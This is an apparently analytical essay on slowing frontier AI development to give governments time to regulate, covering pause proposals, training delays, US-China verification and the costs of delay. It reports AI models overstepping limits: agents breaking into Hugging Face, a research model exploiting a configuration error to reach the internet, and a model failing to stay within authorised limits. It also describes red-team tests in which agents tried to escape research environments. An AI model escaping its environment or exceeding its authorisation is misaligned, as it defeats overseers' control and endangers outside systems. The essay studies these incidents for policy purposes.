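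The time savings measured so far are small. In late 2024 about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. If everyone working on a two-year law saved as much, and nothing else held it up, the law would be ready about six weeks sooner. These were people's own estimates, and METR's trial with programmers gives reason to doubt such estimates. A separate evaluation at Britain's business department found no firm evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. AI tools have improved greatly since these studies.

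Some tasks may gain more from AI. In 2025 the British government used an AI tool to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the tool found nearly the same themes as officials. The United Arab Emirates expects AI to make lawmaking 70% faster, though this is only a plan. In enforcement, the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in one year.

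Errors can spread just as quickly. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare-benefit claims for checks and wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters, many of whom waited years for redress. Using language models for policy advice creates subtler problems. Carvão and colleagues warn that the scores models give AI bills vary with the wording of the request and the model used, and rest on value judgments that users can't easily see.

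Faster paperwork also doesn't resolve disagreement. Even if AI had made the final checks and formalities of the EU's AI Act instant, the Act would still have taken 31 months. Vaintrob hopes that software could find compromises by pooling what different groups want. That might work where the groups have misunderstood each other, but no drafting tool would have changed the White House's opinion of the Utah bill. Lobbyists can use AI too, and if they flood an agency with detailed objections, the agency has more to answer.

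Buying AI also makes a government depend on companies it is supposed to regulate. An agency that relied on Claude Fable 5 in June would have lost access for 18 days because of another agency's order. Vaintrob worries that suppliers could use their position to escape oversight, and that the parts of government that adopt AI first will take over work from the rest. Because most contracts are in the Defense Department, the executive branch is likely to gain the most. If a president's agencies could draft and enforce orders in a day, Congress and the courts would still need months to examine them.

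### What could take months instead of years

| Part of the response | Recent record | What the proposals could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of an incident | 84 days (Medicare portal) | 2 to 7 days after the developer discovers it |
| Restricting a foreseen kind of danger | At least 11 months for a new law | 1 to 2 months, once a trigger exists |
| Writing technical standards | Over 3 years (EU) | 6 months, if Kelly's deadline holds |
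| Preparing companies and auditors | Up to 50 months (EU high-risk duties) | Months, if auditors and standards already exist |
| Agreeing on a new law | 11 to 39 months | Little change |

The six-month figure is the least certain, because Kelly's agencies would have to invent tests that the Institute for Security and Technology thinks nobody has yet. A default rule can force the agencies to publish a standard, but it can't ensure that the standard is good.

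Some of the time in the last row is wasted, such as when a bill waits for a busy committee. The rest goes to debating questions that testing can't settle, including how much risk justifies stopping a company and who should pay if the government is wrong. Public comment and court review also take months, but they let outsiders catch mistakes and stop officials from favouring friends. Governments can hold the debate before an emergency and the court hearing just after an order, so that neither delays the first response. AP reports that a campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to give Congress more time to write a good law by halting frontier development in the meantime.

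## Slowing AI development to gain time

Governments would have more time to respond if AI developers slowed down, and many people at those companies want to be able to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Such tools do not yet exist, according to the letter, as quoted in Fortune (2026). The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

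The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not ask for a pause. The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no company thinks it can slow down alone.

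### Amodei's three steps

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, as METR later found at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

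His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind between competitors could be illegal.
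3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, giving outside evaluators access. Six METR researchers have had this access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks these evaluators have less access than employees because the companies also want to protect trade secrets.

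Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

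President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The commentator Alberto quotes both in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concludes that the slowdown will not happen.

### Training, release and rate of improvement

Developers can pause training, delay a release or slow the rate at which each model improves the next. Pausing training postpones the capability itself, so nobody, including the developer, can misuse it in the meantime. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It used the time to secure its research environments and test them against attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI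 Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models, and resumed after 11 days, on 1 October. During the pause, it had AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed several previously unknown flaws they found (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to continue. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and in late October they still had not verified OpenAI's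 repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's current pause is longer. The company has postponed pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

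Delaying a model's release gives software owners time to repair flaws before criminals can use the model to exploit them. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November but has since put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

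Musk's suggestion would do little about the danger that most worries Amodei, because the developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so the next model may arrive just as soon. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

Slowing the rate of improvement addresses the feedback loop directly. Anthropic is trying out a rule that bars it from using a new frontier model to make future models more capable until 14 days after training ends. Safety and security research is exempt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes making a waiting period of this kind a legal requirement. According to Mynavi News, it would last 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency could extend it.

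If a developer took six months to build each frontier model and did no capability research during a mandatory wait between models, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 7% and a 90-day wait by about a third. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. A wait would slow development much more in an intelligence explosion. If AI could build its successor in a week, it could produce 52 generations a year without a wait, 17 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

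The table applies these delays to a government that needs two years to respond. It assumes that AI's time horizon would otherwise double every four months, that progress stops during each pause or wait, and that every leading developer slows down equally.

| Slowdown | Growth in time horizon over two years |
|---|---|
| None | 64-fold |
| One 11-day pause | 60-fold |
| One six-week pause | 50-fold |
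| 14-day wait after each model | 48-fold |
| 90-day wait after each model | 16-fold |
| One-year pause | 8-fold |

The pauses so far were too short to have helped such a government much, even if every company had joined in. They were meant to give a company time to repair its own systems, and they lasted long enough for that.

### How long one group can wait for another

If one of two equally advanced companies stops, the world gains no time, because the other still reaches the next capability on the same date. The company that stopped may still end up with a safer model. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay.

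Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. The current delay shows that Anthropic will still give up some time voluntarily. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic seems very unlikely to wait a year by itself.

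A group of developers that slows down alone can't delay the frontier by more than its lead. Even if all the leading companies slowed down together, other developers could keep improving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that these trail the best models by about four months. If the leaders stopped completely and open-weight developers continued as before, the open models would catch up in about four months. If the leaders continued at half speed, catching up would take about eight months, but the leaders would make four months' progress in that time, so the delay would still be about four months.

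Four months is a rough estimate, and the real lead could be longer for three reasons. Some followers train their models on the answers of leading models, so they might slow down too if the leaders did. The leaders also have unreleased models, which a comparison of public ones leaves out. Finally, open models may do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. But the lead might be shorter for a particular dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws.

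Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Amodei is right, American companies could gain up to a year by slowing down together. Gaining the second year he hopes for would require China to slow down too, or its developers to fall further behind.

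An Anthropic co-founder wants to extend democracies' lead over China by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of models (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power. Extending the lead could gain time without China's consent, but it also gives China less reason to cooperate, as the *Global Times* reaction suggests.

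Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, competition is his main objection, and a treaty could address it. Otherwise, he needs to explain why AI's benefits are worth the risk even without a race.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, also objects that such rules would let the leading developers write the law and keep others out. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies with models at or near the frontier. This would spare most start-ups but could make it harder to catch up with Anthropic.

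### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

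Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. According to China's state news agency, Xi said the countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both statements, neither of which includes a limit on the pace of development. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI [superintelligence]" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

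The warning channel could help governments recognise a speed-up in AI research sooner, but a slowdown would need an agreement that each side could check. How hard it is to check depends on what the agreement limits. Very large training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips, monitor data centres' power use and examine records of what the chips did. They would also have to rule out hidden data centres.

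A waiting period is much harder to verify, because nobody outside a data centre can tell whether a model is answering customers or designing its successor. Inspectors would need to see which model does which research, and American companies hesitate to give that kind of access even to American evaluators. China and the United States would have to give that access to each other's inspectors or to a body they both trusted.

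Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process to design verification, drawing on decades of arms control between rivals. That experience is useful, but AI experiments are harder to count than missiles. A first agreement could more realistically limit the size of training runs and leave smaller research alone, although better algorithms would gradually make that limit less effective.

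### What governments would have to finish in a year

A slowdown helps governments only if they use the extra time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei jokingly compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. His plan does not depend entirely on governments, since he would spend much of the time on safety research inside companies. That research could make models safer even if Congress did nothing. But the public would have to trust what the companies said, and the research would not help with a company that refused to take part.

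For the United States, an extra year would have to be long enough to:

- pass a law that gives evaluators access to unreleased models and gives officials an emergency power to stop dangerous ones
- write the regulations that put the law into effect
- hire and equip enough government testers
- agree on tests and safety standards, and license auditors who can apply them

Even if Congress acts quickly, the first compulsory reviews will probably not start before the end of 2028. A one-year slowdown would delay the models due at the end of 2027 until then. That would be just enough time, but only if Congress started in January and passed a disputed law as quickly as the popular Take It Down Act, and the president did not veto it. At the pace of the EU's AI Act, even two extra years would run out before the law imposed any duties on companies.

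Governments have wasted extra time before. The White House took 18 months to produce DNA rules that were due in 90 days. The EU has now given itself extra time, postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems built into products. If the technical standards are late again, the postponement will have achieved little.

A slowdown tied to specific safeguards would probably work better than one of fixed length. Anthropic says it will start pretraining in January only if its security and alignment have improved enough. A law could let training proceed once evaluators had confirmed that specified safeguards were in place. The law would also need to give the evaluators a deadline.

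### What a delay would cost

The strongest reason not to slow AI development is that doing so could delay medical advances. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, and that a one-year slowdown delayed this by a year. Six million people would then die whose deaths AI would otherwise have prevented.

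A delay would, on average, save at least as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by at least 0.075 percentage points. For a disaster that killed 100 million, it would have to lower the chance by six percentage points. People who fear extinction will therefore accept a delay much more readily than those who expect serious but limited harm. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research would lower either risk.

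The figure of six million is probably too high. Researchers could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and drugs already in trials, such as rentosertib, would not be delayed. A treatment that only a later model could discover would still arrive up to a year late, unless that model also shortened the trials. A slowdown could preserve some of this progress by exempting specialised medical models, which are not Amodei's main worry.

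### Who can choose the pace

Over days or weeks, the pace of AI development is clearly a choice. OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days, and the Commerce Department caused Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening. Over longer periods, whether the pace is a choice depends on who is trying to change it. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they must adapt to the pace others set. A single company can choose how carefully it develops its own models, but it can delay the frontier only by its lead, which is a few months at best.

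The US government has much more control, because most of the leading developers are American. It could require all of them to slow down, which would also remove their fear of losing to each other. If Amodei is right about China, this would gain six to twelve months without any other country's agreement. Gaining two years would probably require China's cooperation and a way to verify it, and neither exists yet. The Trump administration has so far chosen not to use this control.
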